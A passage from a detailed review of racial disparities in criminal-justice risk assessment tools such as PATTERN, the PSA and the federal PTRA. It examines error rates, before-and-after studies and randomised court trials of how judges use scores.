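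Among women, the difference in base rates should have led to a lower false positive rate for Black women than for white women. Only 27% of Black women reoffended, compared with 34% of white women, but 21% of Black women and 20% of white women had a medium or high general rating. The false positive rate was 13% for Black women and 11% for white women. It would have been 8% for Black women if their ratings had had the same predictive value and false negative rate as white women's. Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score, a larger error than for Black men.

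The review includes enough detail for readers to find its mistakes. Its text lists 21.3% as the share of Native American women with a medium or high general rating, but that figure is for the violent score. The general share calculated from the counts in the appendix is 24.6%.

### Which items produce the gap

Black men averaged 42.8 points on the general score and white men 29.8, a gap of 13 points. The scoring guide and the share of each group in every category are public, so anyone can calculate how much each item contributes to the gap.

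| Item | Contribution to the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Criminal-history points | 6.6 |
| Age | 4.1 |
| History of violence | 0.8 |
| Current violent offence | 0.8 |
| All other items combined | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **13.0** |

Criminal history and age account for about four-fifths of the racial gap in PATTERN scores. Programmes and work narrow the gap by about 0.3 points, because Black men had completed a few more of them. Outsiders could not calculate this breakdown for COMPAS because its scoring is not public.

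Deciding whether those two items should count for less is harder. They carry the most points because they were strongly linked to reoffending in the data used to build the tool, and giving them less weight would probably make the tool's predictions of arrest worse. The table can't show how much of the difference in criminal history comes from policing.

The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that, after public comment on the first version, the tool's developers removed two inputs that people believed were making racial disparities worse: age at first arrest and whether someone had surrendered voluntarily. They made several other changes at the same time. The AUC of the men's general score fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, so removing the inputs reduced accuracy only slightly, but the review doesn't isolate how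 much their removal narrowed the racial gap.

### What the yearly reviews changed

The first outside reviewers found errors in how the developers had coded and scored the data. When they corrected the errors and refitted the model, 37 of 60 weights changed. About 11% of men and 10% of women in custody would have moved to a different risk level, and more than 4% of each would have crossed the line between low and medium risk. The Bureau of Prisons also reassessed 1,745 people whose risk levels were wrong because of typing errors in the published scoring sheet.

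This was more a success for compulsory review than for public scoring. The reviewers found the errors by checking the developers' datasets and computer code. Because the published sheet was wrong, a prisoner could have added up his points correctly and still got the wrong total.

Staff also made mistakes in using the sheet. In November 2020 the Bureau compared the risk levels staff had calculated by hand with those from a computer program, and more than 20% differed. PATTERN was simple enough to score by hand, but staff evidently didn't do so reliably. The Bureau has since automated the scoring.

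In April 2022 the government adopted a corrected version, and the Attorney General changed the cut-offs on the general scores. The National Institute of Justice reports that the new cut-offs reduced the tool's racial impact. But a given score still meant different things for different groups, and the reviewers found similar predictive bias in the original and corrected versions.

The general score increasingly overstated Black men's risk over time. The reviewers found no significant overstatement for those released in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, but the score overstated risk by 2 percentage points for those released in 2016, 3 points for 2017 and more than 6 for 2019. The reviewers suggest that changes in arrest rates over time may have contributed, but note that the score had overstated Black women's risk from the start.

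A simple adjustment could easily help one group while harming another. If the government raised the cut-off on the general score, fewer Black men would wrongly get a medium rating, but even more Native American men who go on to reoffend would get a low one. Subtracting points from only Black prisoners' scores would correct the general score, but it would be legally doubtful and would be the wrong correction for the violent score.

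The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2023) announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to work out which released prisoners were convicted again, so that PATTERN might predict reconviction instead of rearrest. In August 2024 the National Institute of Justice did not know when those data would be ready, but it expected that using them might reduce some of the bias. That depends on whether arrests without convictions explain the difference in outcomes between the groups, which nobody can check until the data exist.

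The yearly reviews seem to have stopped. As of January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* listed no revalidation of PATTERN after August 2024. The next review was due to cover people released from October 2019 to September 2020, the first group to include prisoners who had PATTERN scores while in custody. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) set up an office to carry out the First Step Act. Its listed duties include calculating credits and monitoring compliance with the law, but the announcement doesn't mention revalidating PATTERN or reducing its racial disparities.

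In the journal article *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) found, as the official reviews had, that PATTERN was accurate in all five racial and ethnic groups but overpredicted reoffending for some and underpredicted it for others. Labrecque and Hester were also the government's reviewers, so the article adds little independent confirmation.

### One scoring sheet in two places

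PATTERN is used in a single national prison system, so its audits can't be used to test whether a public score works the same way in different places. *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race* (Hamilton, 2021) tested this for the Public Safety Assessment by comparing 36,298 released defendants in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, with 161,330 in Kentucky. About 82% of the Cook County group were Black, and 83% of the Kentucky group were white.

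Hamilton used the new-arrest scale and counted scores of 1 and 2 as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 and 6 as high. In the error rates below, only a high score counts as a prediction of arrest.

| | Cook County, white | Cook County, Black | Kentucky, white | Kentucky, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | 9.1% | 12.5% | 9.9% | 16.2% |
| Base rate | 13.2% | 19.9% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| Arrested, low rating | 8.6% | 14.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
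| Arrested, medium rating | 16.1% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| Arrested, high rating | 23.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| False positive rate | 8.0% | 11.5% | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| False negative rate | 83.7% | 83.8% | 79.8% | 69.5% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The PSA's predictive bias ran in opposite directions in Cook County and Kentucky. In Cook County, Black defendants were arrested more often than white defendants with the same rating, so the PSA understated Black defendants' risk of arrest. In Kentucky, it slightly overstated their risk. A county therefore can't tell from the scoring sheet, or from another county's audit, which direction the bias will take locally.

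The Kentucky errors are small, about one percentage point at each level, and Wang and colleagues also found the PSA's point totals roughly calibrated there. But the false positive rates differ by nearly six percentage points, even though Black and white defendants had almost the same base rate. More Black defendants had high ratings, and Hamilton attributes such differences to criminal history, which supplies 11 of the scale's 13 points. Nearly equal base rates evidently don't guarantee equal error rates, even when a score corresponds to about the same risk in both groups.

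The Cook County result could also come from label bias, if Chicago police were quicker to arrest Black defendants. The AUC of 0.56 for Black defendants is a more straightforward weakness, because it means the tool's three rating levels ranked them only a little better than chance.

Hamilton suggests that the PSA may do better in Kentucky because its developers partly trained it there. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the developers have published the points but not the data they used to choose them. The tool's owner reported that, in its early studies, defendants of different races with the same score reoffended at similar rates, but Hamilton found no published evidence for this.

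The PSA's racial gaps in false positive rates are only a few points wide largely because of the choice of cut-off, so they are not good evidence that the PSA is fairer than COMPAS or PATTERN. If medium ratings also counted as predictions of arrest, as they did in ProPublica's audit, the rates would be about 68% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants in Cook County, and about 64% and 51% in Kentucky. The tools also predict different outcomes for different populations, so none of these audits can show whether publishing a formula makes racial gaps smaller.

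### When race records are poor

All these audits depend on knowing each person's race, which is missing from some records, including many in Virginia. An auditor can drop those cases, but the remaining ones may not be typical of the whole group.

Auditors in lending and insurance often infer missing race from surnames and addresses. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show why this is risky. Some people end up in the wrong group, so each group's measured rate becomes a mixture of the true rates. With two groups and random errors,

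*measured gap = true gap × (Black share of people labelled Black − Black share of people labelled white)*

Suppose a tool's actual false positive rates are 40% for Black people and 20% for white people. If 10% of the people labelled Black are white, and 10% of those labelled white are Black, an auditor will measure rates of 38% and 22%. The measured gap will be 16 points instead of 20.

Errors in guessing a person's race are rarely random. Methods that infer race from surname and address are more likely to mislabel a Black person who lives in a mostly white area, and that person's chance of arrest may differ from other Black people's. Xin and colleagues found that such non-random errors can make a measured disparity either too small or too large. Their data came from car insurance in North Carolina, but the same problem would arise in a court that guessed defendants' race.

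Even complete records may use different racial and ethnic categories. The federal prison data count Hispanic people separately, but a county might record many of them as white. If the PATTERN reviewers had combined Hispanic and white men, the false positive rate for the combined group would have been 21%, compared with 19% for white men alone. That would hardly change the comparison with Black men, but the effect could be larger in a county where Hispanic and white men's rates are further apart.

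Better record-keeping can't solve the problem of small groups. The PATTERN review included only 96 Asian women, and one of them had a violent arrest within three years. PATTERN had given her a minimum or low rating, so the false negative rate for Asian women on the violent score was 100%.

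## Racial gaps in decisions before and after tools were adopted

Lawson and colleagues looked for studies published since 2000 on how tools had affected racial gaps in officials' decisions, which audits of scores can't show. They identified 21, all from the United States, covering 13 tools. Ten found that the tool neither created nor widened a racial gap. Eight reported a benefit, and three found that one racial group had fared worse because of the tool.

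### What the 21 studies compared

Lawson and colleagues conclude that the evidence is sufficient to support using risk assessment tools, especially before trial. The totals favour the tools, but the reviewers judged six of the studies strong, seven moderate and eight weak. They rated each study on eight aspects of quality, including its design, case selection and control for other differences between groups.

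Twelve studies compared decisions before and after a tool was adopted. The reviewers regard this as the best design, but only two of the twelve studies were strong. Six others looked only at decisions made after adoption, so they couldn't show whether a gap existed before. The remaining three used simulations, one of them alongside a randomised trial.

The two strong before-and-after studies come from Texas and Indiana. The Texas study covered 143,092 cases. Before the tool was adopted, non-white and Hispanic defendants were 10% less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail (a sum a defendant must pay to leave jail) and 40% more likely to be in jail before trial. Both gaps narrowed afterward. In the Indiana study of 7,204 defendants, judges using the tool released more people of both races without money bail. The racial gaps in their decisions stayed about the same,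 even though the tool had predictive bias.

The eight favourable studies are a mixed group. The table gives the result of each as Lawson and colleagues summarise it.

| Place | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Bail and pretrial detention | Racial gaps narrowed |
| Oregon | Youth detention | Detention fell and the racial gap narrowed |
| Kentucky | Bail | Release without money bail rose for both groups, but more for white defendants |
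| Pennsylvania | Youth detention | Detention rates fell by similar amounts for Black and white youths |
| Ohio | Bail | Money bail became less common for minority defendants; no comparison with white defendants |
| Louisiana | Youth detention | About as many Black youths detained as before; no comparison with white youths |
| Minnesota | Places on prison programmes | Simulation: fairer allocation if staff had followed the tool |
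| United States | Pretrial release | Simulation: better decisions, with larger gains for white defendants |

Only the Texas and Oregon studies clearly show a racial gap narrowing in real decisions. Oregon introduced its tool as part of a wider effort to keep young people out of detention, so the tool may not account for all of the narrowing. The Kentucky study seems to be in the wrong category, because the reform helped white defendants more, which widens the gap. Lawson and colleagues put another study of the same Kentucky law, which had much the same result, among the ten that found no effect.

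The three unfavourable studies also differ on which group fared worse. In Kansas, white probationers with low scores received longer sentences than Black probationers with similar scores. In Kentucky, between 2014 and 2017, a moderate or high score raised the odds of money bail more for Black defendants than for white defendants, but the study had no data from before the tool. The third study, on sentencing in Virginia, had data from before the tool and also found harm to Black defendants. The reviewers rated both the Kentucky and Virginia studies as weak.

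### Twenty years of federal recommendations

The largest recent before-and-after study concerns the PTRA, the federal pretrial tool, which officers began using in 2009 when advising judges on detention. Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, examined 653,643 cases from October 2004 to March 2024, all involving Black or white defendants who were not Hispanic. For each month they calculated

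*ratio = share of Black defendants recommended for detention / share of white defendants recommended for detention*

Based on a straight line fitted to the monthly figures, Black defendants were 68% more likely than white defendants to get a detention recommendation in 2004 and 17% more likely in 2024. These recommendations matter because judges' decisions agree with them 87% of the time.

The researchers then used an interrupted time series, which fits a line that can jump or change slope on dates chosen in advance. They chose October 2011, when officers first completed the PTRA before the hearing in more than half of cases, and July 2014, when the time spent on it began to count towards officers' official workload. The fitted line was

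*ratio = 1.563 + 0.001 × months since October 2004*

*− 0.079 from October 2011 − 0.005 × months since October 2011*

*− 0.027 from July 2014 + 0.002 × months since July 2014*

According to this model, the ratio rose slowly to about 1.64 by the autumn of 2011, then dropped to 1.56. The −0.005 is a change in slope, so after the drop the ratio fell by about 0.004 a month. The changes in 2014 were too small to distinguish from chance. The model's line starts at 1.56 and ends at about 1.18, a smaller overall decline than the straight line shows.

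The timing is consistent with the PTRA having helped. Lowenkamp and colleagues suggest that it may have given officers a more structured way to decide, so they relied less on criminal history. The sudden drop in 2011 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.157), but the change in slope is better supported. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for charge type and the overall detention rate.

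They also forecast what the ratio would have been without the tool, and found that the actual ratio after October 2011 averaged 0.30 below the forecast. This difference is large, but it depends on projecting seven years of earlier data more than twelve years ahead.

A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. The PTRA was introduced throughout the federal system, and the researchers couldn't find similar districts that used it at very different rates. Any national change in policing or charging at about the same time could have produced the same pattern. Racial gaps were also narrowing elsewhere. Lowenkamp and colleagues cite an analysis in which the ratio of Black to white imprisonment in state prisons fell from 8.2 to 4.9 between 2000 and 2020, a change in which the PTRA played no part. They say their results don't prove that the tool caused the decline in the federal system.

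The choice of October 2011 adds to the uncertainty. A form completed before a hearing was available to the officer, but it may not have influenced the recommendation. And if officers adopted the tool gradually, there is no obvious reason for its effect to appear suddenly when use passed 50%.

The ratio can also mislead because it tends to shrink as detention becomes more common. If officers recommend detention for 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants, and both figures later rise by 20 percentage points, the ratio falls from about 1.67 to 1.4 even though the gap is still 20 points.

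| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants recommended for detention | 50% | 70% |
| White defendants recommended for detention | 30% | 50% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 20 | 20 |
| Ratio of detention recommendations, Black to white | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| Ratio of release recommendations, Black to white | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The detention ratio improves, the difference stays the same, and Black defendants' chance of a release recommendation falls relative to white defendants'. Federal detention did rise over the period, and more than two-thirds of federal defendants are now jailed before trial. The researchers adjusted for the detention rate, which makes its rise a less likely explanation for the change in 2011. But the headline fall from 1.68 to 1.17 is not adjusted in this way, and the article doesn't give each group's detention rates over time, so readers can't tell how far the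 gap narrowed in percentage points.

Christopher Lowenkamp also helped develop the PTRA and works for the federal office that runs pretrial services. These ties are a good reason for an independent team to repeat the analysis, though they don't make the figures wrong.

### Kentucky's bail recommendation

A reform in Kentucky allows a better comparison, because it affected some defendants and not others. The state has used a pretrial score since 1976, and the version in force in 2011 was a points system that anyone could read. McKay (2025) lists its twelve questions in *Who decides?*. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges learned the risk level but not the exact score.

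In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with a low or moderate rating, and made no recommendation for those with a high rating. In the months before the law, 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the high-risk defendants as a comparison group:

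*effect = change in no-money bail for low and moderate ratings − change for high ratings*

The effect was an increase of 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%. The high-risk group's rate hardly changed, which suggests that the increase didn't come from something else making Kentucky's judges more lenient towards everyone that summer. The federal study had no such check.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap had been 6.5 points before the law, partly because those below the cut-off had a better risk label and fewer felony convictions. The gap therefore grew by about 6.2 points, which could be attributed to the recommendation. However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had already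 been doing in an estimated 80% of cases. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. This is a substantial effect, since only 16% of people just above the cut-off avoided money bail and judges could already see the score on which the recommendation was based.

An earlier version of the analysis broke the results down by race. Before the law, judges set no money bail for about 30% of Black defendants and 31% of white defendants with low or moderate risk ratings. The recommendation raised that rate by 9.4 points for Black defendants and 17.5 points for white defendants, so the gap widened by about eight points even though the law recommended the same thing for both groups.

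One possible reason is that individual judges treated the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race. The Intercept reported a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate rating and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who was first to study the 2011 law, told the reporter that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants.

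But most of the gap seems to have come from differences between judges. When the analysis allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer distinguishable from chance. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, and their response to the law was about 4 points smaller for every 10-percentage-point increase in the Black share of their caseload. Stevenson's own study, which covered about a million cases from 2009 to 2016, also found that white defendants gained more and that regional differences explained the gap.

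An invented state with two counties shows how this can happen. Judges in both counties start by setting no money bail for 30% of defendants. After a new recommendation, the city judges raise that to 35% and the rural judges to 50%, and every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. If 80% of Black defendants are in the city and 80% of white defendants are in the rural county, the statewide rates become

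*Black defendants: 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% = 38%*

*White defendants: 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 50% = 47%*

A nine-point gap appears where there was none before the reform. Comparing defendants only within counties will show no effect on racial disparity, while comparing them across the whole state will show an increase. Both results are correct, but Black defendants in the state are still worse off relative to white defendants than before. The remedy would be to get city judges to follow the recommendation as often as rural judges do, since a different scoring formula wouldn't solve the problem.

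If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges responded to the scores.

The law's effect also faded. According to The Intercept's account of Stevenson's study, release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, so a study that stopped after one year would have greatly overstated the reform's success. Kentucky replaced its own tool with the PSA in 2013, and the change affected neither the number of people released nor racial disparities. The switch is a useful test of how much the choice of points score matters when judges remain free to decide as they did before.

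### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia has given judges a risk score to consider at sentencing, and its tool is reputed to be a national model. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". Their fuller 2019 study of Virginia covered 58,744 felony cases from 2001 to 2004, before and after the state adopted the tool. According to a summary by Lawson and colleagues, the tool had little effect on racial gaps in imprisonment and sentence length statewide, but the gaps grew in the courts that used it most.

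*Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the risk assessment tool, and a survey showed that they were divided over whether they should use it. The statewide average may therefore hide opposite changes in different courts.

The Virginia result gives reason to doubt that closer adherence to a score will reduce disparity, but it isn't conclusive. Courts that relied heavily on the tool may have differed from other courts in ways that also affected sentences. Lawson and colleagues rated the study weak, partly because it was unclear which other factors it adjusted for.

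In contrast, judges in Florida's youth courts were more likely to go beyond the recommended penalty when the young person was Black, according to a study of 56,913 cases, which the reviewers rated as strong. Following the recommendations would have eliminated that source of disparity. The two findings are compatible because following a tool narrows a racial gap if the gap in its recommendations is smaller than the gap in what judges would do on their own, and widens it if the tool's gap is larger.

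### Simulated rules in New York City

Researchers can compare those two gaps by applying a decision rule to past cases and counting whom it would have detained. The Center for Court Innovation did this with about 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015, of whom 49% were Black, 36% Hispanic and 14% white. For the study, it built a points score, never used by the courts, that predicted rearrest within two years from age, sex, current charge and criminal history.

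The score sorted people into five risk categories and ranked them about equally well in all three groups, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.74. The table shows the share of each group that judges detained and the share that four simple rules would have detained.

| Rule | Black | Hispanic | White | Black–white gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% | 9 |
| Detain the two highest risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% | 19 |
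| Detain only the highest category | 22% | 16% | 10% | 12 |
| Detain for a violent felony or domestic violence charge, whatever the score | 21% | 19% | 15% | 6 |
| Detain for such a charge, but only in the two highest categories | 13% | 14% | 13% | 0 |

Detaining everyone in the two highest categories would have doubled the detention gap between Black and white defendants. Detaining only those in the highest category would have cut the detention rate for Black defendants from 31% to 22%, but white defendants would have benefited even more. That would be progress if the aim is to jail fewer Black people, but not if it is to treat the groups more equally.

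The Center recommends the last rule, which combines the charge with the score. It would have halved detention and almost removed the racial gap. The false positive rates would have been 16% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants, compared with 23% and 10% if judges had detained everyone in the two highest categories.

But the published figures for this rule are hard to reconcile with its description. Of every 100 Black defendants, 43 were arrested again and 57 were not. A false positive rate of 16% means the rule would have detained about 9 of those 57. It detained 13 in all, so only about 4 of them, or 30%, were arrested again. Yet the rule was supposed to pick people from the two highest risk categories, where the same calculation gives a rearrest rate of about 65% for Black defendants.

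The simulation may have detained some people with lower scores than the description allows. That seems more likely than the other explanation, that people with violent charges were arrested again much less often than others with similar scores. The Center also tested a version limited to violent charges in the highest category, and its figures imply that about 60% of the people detained were arrested again. Someone should check the calculation before a court relies on it to adopt the rule.

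The comparison with real judges has problems too. The simulation scores judges on how well they predicted rearrest, but New York law at the time didn't allow them to consider public safety explicitly when setting bail. The study also didn't adjust for time spent in jail, so it may count some people as needlessly detained when jail itself prevented a new arrest.

### What simulations assume about judges

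The results for all four New York rules depend on every judge following them in every case. That seems unlikely, since judges in Kentucky often ignored the recommendation, some much more than others. If judges in the parts of New York with the most Black defendants had followed the combined rule least, a racial gap could have appeared even though the rule itself had none.

The simulations also assume that police and prosecutors would not change their behavior. Under a rule that reserves detention for violent charges, the prosecutor's choice of charge can determine whether someone goes to jail. If prosecutors responded by bringing more serious charges, or did so more often against Black defendants, the benefit would shrink.

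A federal simulation makes the same assumption about compliance but has a more favourable result for a score-based rule. Lina Montoya, Jennifer Skeem and Lowenkamp estimated what would happen if the PTRA decided who was released. Lowenkamp and colleagues, who are the same three researchers, report that detention would fall by 39% for Black defendants and 27.3% for white defendants. The effect on the ratio between the groups would be

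*new ratio = old ratio × (1 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.273) = old ratio × 0.84*

For instance, if officials were detaining 60% of Black defendants and 50% of white defendants, the policy would lower both rates to about 36% or 37% and almost eliminate the gap.

The estimate comes from a manuscript that was still unpublished in 2024, and it needs the same independent check as the study of federal recommendations. It also applies to a policy the federal courts don't have. Officers and judges may disregard the PTRA, so the actual effect of releasing more people on its advice would depend on how often, and for which defendants, they followed it.

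## Experiments on how people use risk scores

In before-and-after studies, it is hard to separate a tool's effect from other changes at the same time. If researchers randomly choose which cases come with a score, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and any difference in decisions beyond chance comes from the score. Researchers have run such experiments in a real court, with judges reading invented cases, and with members of the public. The results give little reason to expect people to notice a model's mistakes just because they can read its formula.

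### Even and odd case numbers in Dane County

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where officials were worried about racial disparities. In the trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff printed the defendant's PSA scores, a bail recommendation, and the age and criminal-history facts behind them; for odd-numbered cases, they printed nothing. Prosecutors couldn't see which number was coming next, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

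At these hearings, a court commissioner chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail. The commissioner always had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job or family. The experiment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations, with more cash bail for people with high scores and less for people with low ones. The table shows decisions for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest.

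| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These shifts can cancel out in the overall figures. In an early analysis of 1,891 first arrests, Imai and colleagues found that commissioners gave signature bonds to 705 of the 948 defendants with a PSA printout and 705 of the 943 without one.

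The new decisions led to no measurable change in missed court dates, violent arrests or days in jail. About 28% of defendants in the PSA group had a new arrest, compared with 27% in the other group. Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA seems to have ranked people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with different scores for missing court missed it at similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a small cash bail. At a score of 5, the PSA led to cash bail for 13 more of every 100 defendants. If 5% of those 13 responded to it, the change would prevent less than one new arrest per 100 defendants.

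In a memo titled *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from January 2020, four years before the final report, county staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody.

### How much the trial can show about race

Griffin and colleagues found no significant effect on any of their measures of racial fairness. The early data show how uncertain such a result is. The table gives the share of each group who received cash bail, calculated from the counts that Imai and colleagues published.

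| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 28.7% (105 of 366) | 29.9% (110 of 368) |
| White men | 24.1% (92 of 381) | 26.6% (100 of 376) |
| Gap between the men, in points | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Non-white women | 21% (17 of 81) | 8% (6 of 73) |
| White women | 21% (24 of 115) | 21% (27 of 131) |

The gap between non-white and white men was 1.2 points smaller with the PSA. But the 95% margin of error on that change is about nine points either way, so the early data are compatible with a gap that shrank by ten points or grew by nearly eight. The full trial had about two and a half times as many cases, which would reduce the margin to roughly six points if the mix of defendants was similar. A margin of that size makes a very large effect on the racial gap unlikely, but a change as big as those in some before-and-after studies could have gone undetected.

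A raw gap can also reflect differences in how the groups would behave on release. Imai and colleagues therefore compared men of the same type, classing defendants as "safe" if they would stay out of trouble whatever the bail decision, "risky" if they would commit misconduct regardless, and in between if a stricter decision would prevent it. Types can't be observed directly, so the researchers estimated them from court records and checked how the results would change if commissioners knew relevant facts missing from those records. Within each type, the PSA had no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white men.

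The PSA seemed to widen the gap between men and women, because commissioners became more lenient with women. In the table, this change appears only among non-white women. The researchers had too few of them to analyse separately, and with several groups to compare, one such difference could easily arise by chance.

### The commissioner, the tool, and both together

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the same early data to test whether the PSA helped commissioners give cash bail to the right people. They counted a decision as a false positive if someone got cash bail but would have had no new arrest if given a signature bond, and as a false negative if someone got a signature bond and then had a new arrest.

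False negatives appear in court records, but false positives don't, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment gets around this. People who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond either receive one, which is correct, or receive cash bail, which is a false positive. Their total share should be the same in both halves of the trial. So

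*change in false positives = share with a signature bond and no new arrest, without the PSA − the same share with the PSA*

With the counts from Imai and colleagues, the change in false positives is 52.4% − 53.1%, a fall of 0.7 percentage points. False negatives fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of all cases. Together, the two kinds of error fell by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this method and also found no significant improvement, either overall or among white or non-white defendants. They did not find that commissioners who saw the PSA became better at choosing which of its recommendations to reject.

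The PSA never decided a case alone in the trial, but the researchers could calculate upper and lower limits on how well it would have done. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while commissioners working without it imposed cash bail in 25%. Following every recommendation would have produced more false positives, particularly for non-white defendants, whose overall error rate would also have risen. The comparison was inconclusive for white defendants.

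This is a reason to keep a person in charge of Dane County's bail decisions, but it doesn't necessarily mean the PSA's points are wrong. The county could make the recommendations more lenient by rewriting its local matrix, without changing the scoring sheet.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and prompted it to choose between cash bail and release. Its choices, too, were harsher than the commissioners', though far more capable models have since replaced it.

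### Following a score and citing it

Court transcripts record the reasons judges give for the kinds of decisions that researchers count in experiments. PBS Wisconsin described a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. "I think it's a close call," the judicial officer said, then ordered the signature bond to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

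The score may well have changed the decision in that case, but the trial suggests that it usually doesn't. Commissioners who saw the PSA followed its recommendation in 75.5% of cases, while those who never saw it made the recommended choice anyway in 69.9%. If seeing a recommendation never made a commissioner less likely to follow it, the PSA changed the decision in only about 7% of the cases where a commissioner followed it. In the rest, citing the score would have lent authority to a decision the commissioner was going to make anyway.

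Commissioners who saw the printout accepted 89% of its recommendations for a signature bond and 52% of those for cash bail. In this county, they mostly used their discretion to be more lenient than the tool. These counts don't show whether they were equally lenient with Black and white defendants. Reporting on Kentucky's judges found a difference in how lenient they were with the two groups.

Interviews could help explain why a judge cites a score in one case and ignores it in the next, or why Virginia's judges disagree about whether to use scores at all. But judges may not know what influenced them, or may prefer not to admit it, so researchers would need to check their answers against their decisions.

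### Invented cases and real court staff

Researchers can change one fact in an invented case and keep everything else the same, which is impossible in a real court. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence a fictional defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, with or without a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one.

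One possible reason is that poverty can count for or against a defendant. A judge may see a hard life as a reason for mercy, but a risk assessment draws the judge's attention to future crime, which poverty can seem to make more likely. If so, a tool could widen a gap between groups even if its scores were perfectly calibrated, by changing how judges think about the defendant. The study varied wealth and not race, so it is only indirect evidence about racial disparity.

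In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) gave 246 people who work in pretrial courts invented cases in which the defendant's race varied. They asked whether each defendant should go free with or without conditions. They also varied how the risk was worded. For example, it might appear as a probability ("a 20% chance of missing court"), as a frequency ("20 out of 100 people") or with a positive framing ("an 80% chance of attending").

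None of these changes in wording affected the recommendations, either overall or for one race. Staff were more likely to recommend conditions for white defendants with a high risk than for those with a low risk, but the level of risk made no significant difference for Black defendants. This evidence suggests that clearer wording would not fix that disparity, although four factors with two versions each make 16 combinations, and 246 people may be too few to reveal a small effect.

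Members of the public have also responded unevenly to risk scores. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people online to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. *Man and Machine*, a review of this research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. False positives fell for both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants the effect of the advice differed by race. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk on the same line of research, reported that seeing scores also made participants more risk-averse.

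Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The shift in Dane County was similarly small, which makes it less likely that the commissioners there were unusually stubborn.

Participants in laboratory studies don't have a defendant in front of them, a reputation to protect, or a lawyer arguing with them. These studies are therefore better at showing that a score can affect groups differently than at showing how large the effect would be in court.

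### Whether a visible formula helps people catch mistakes

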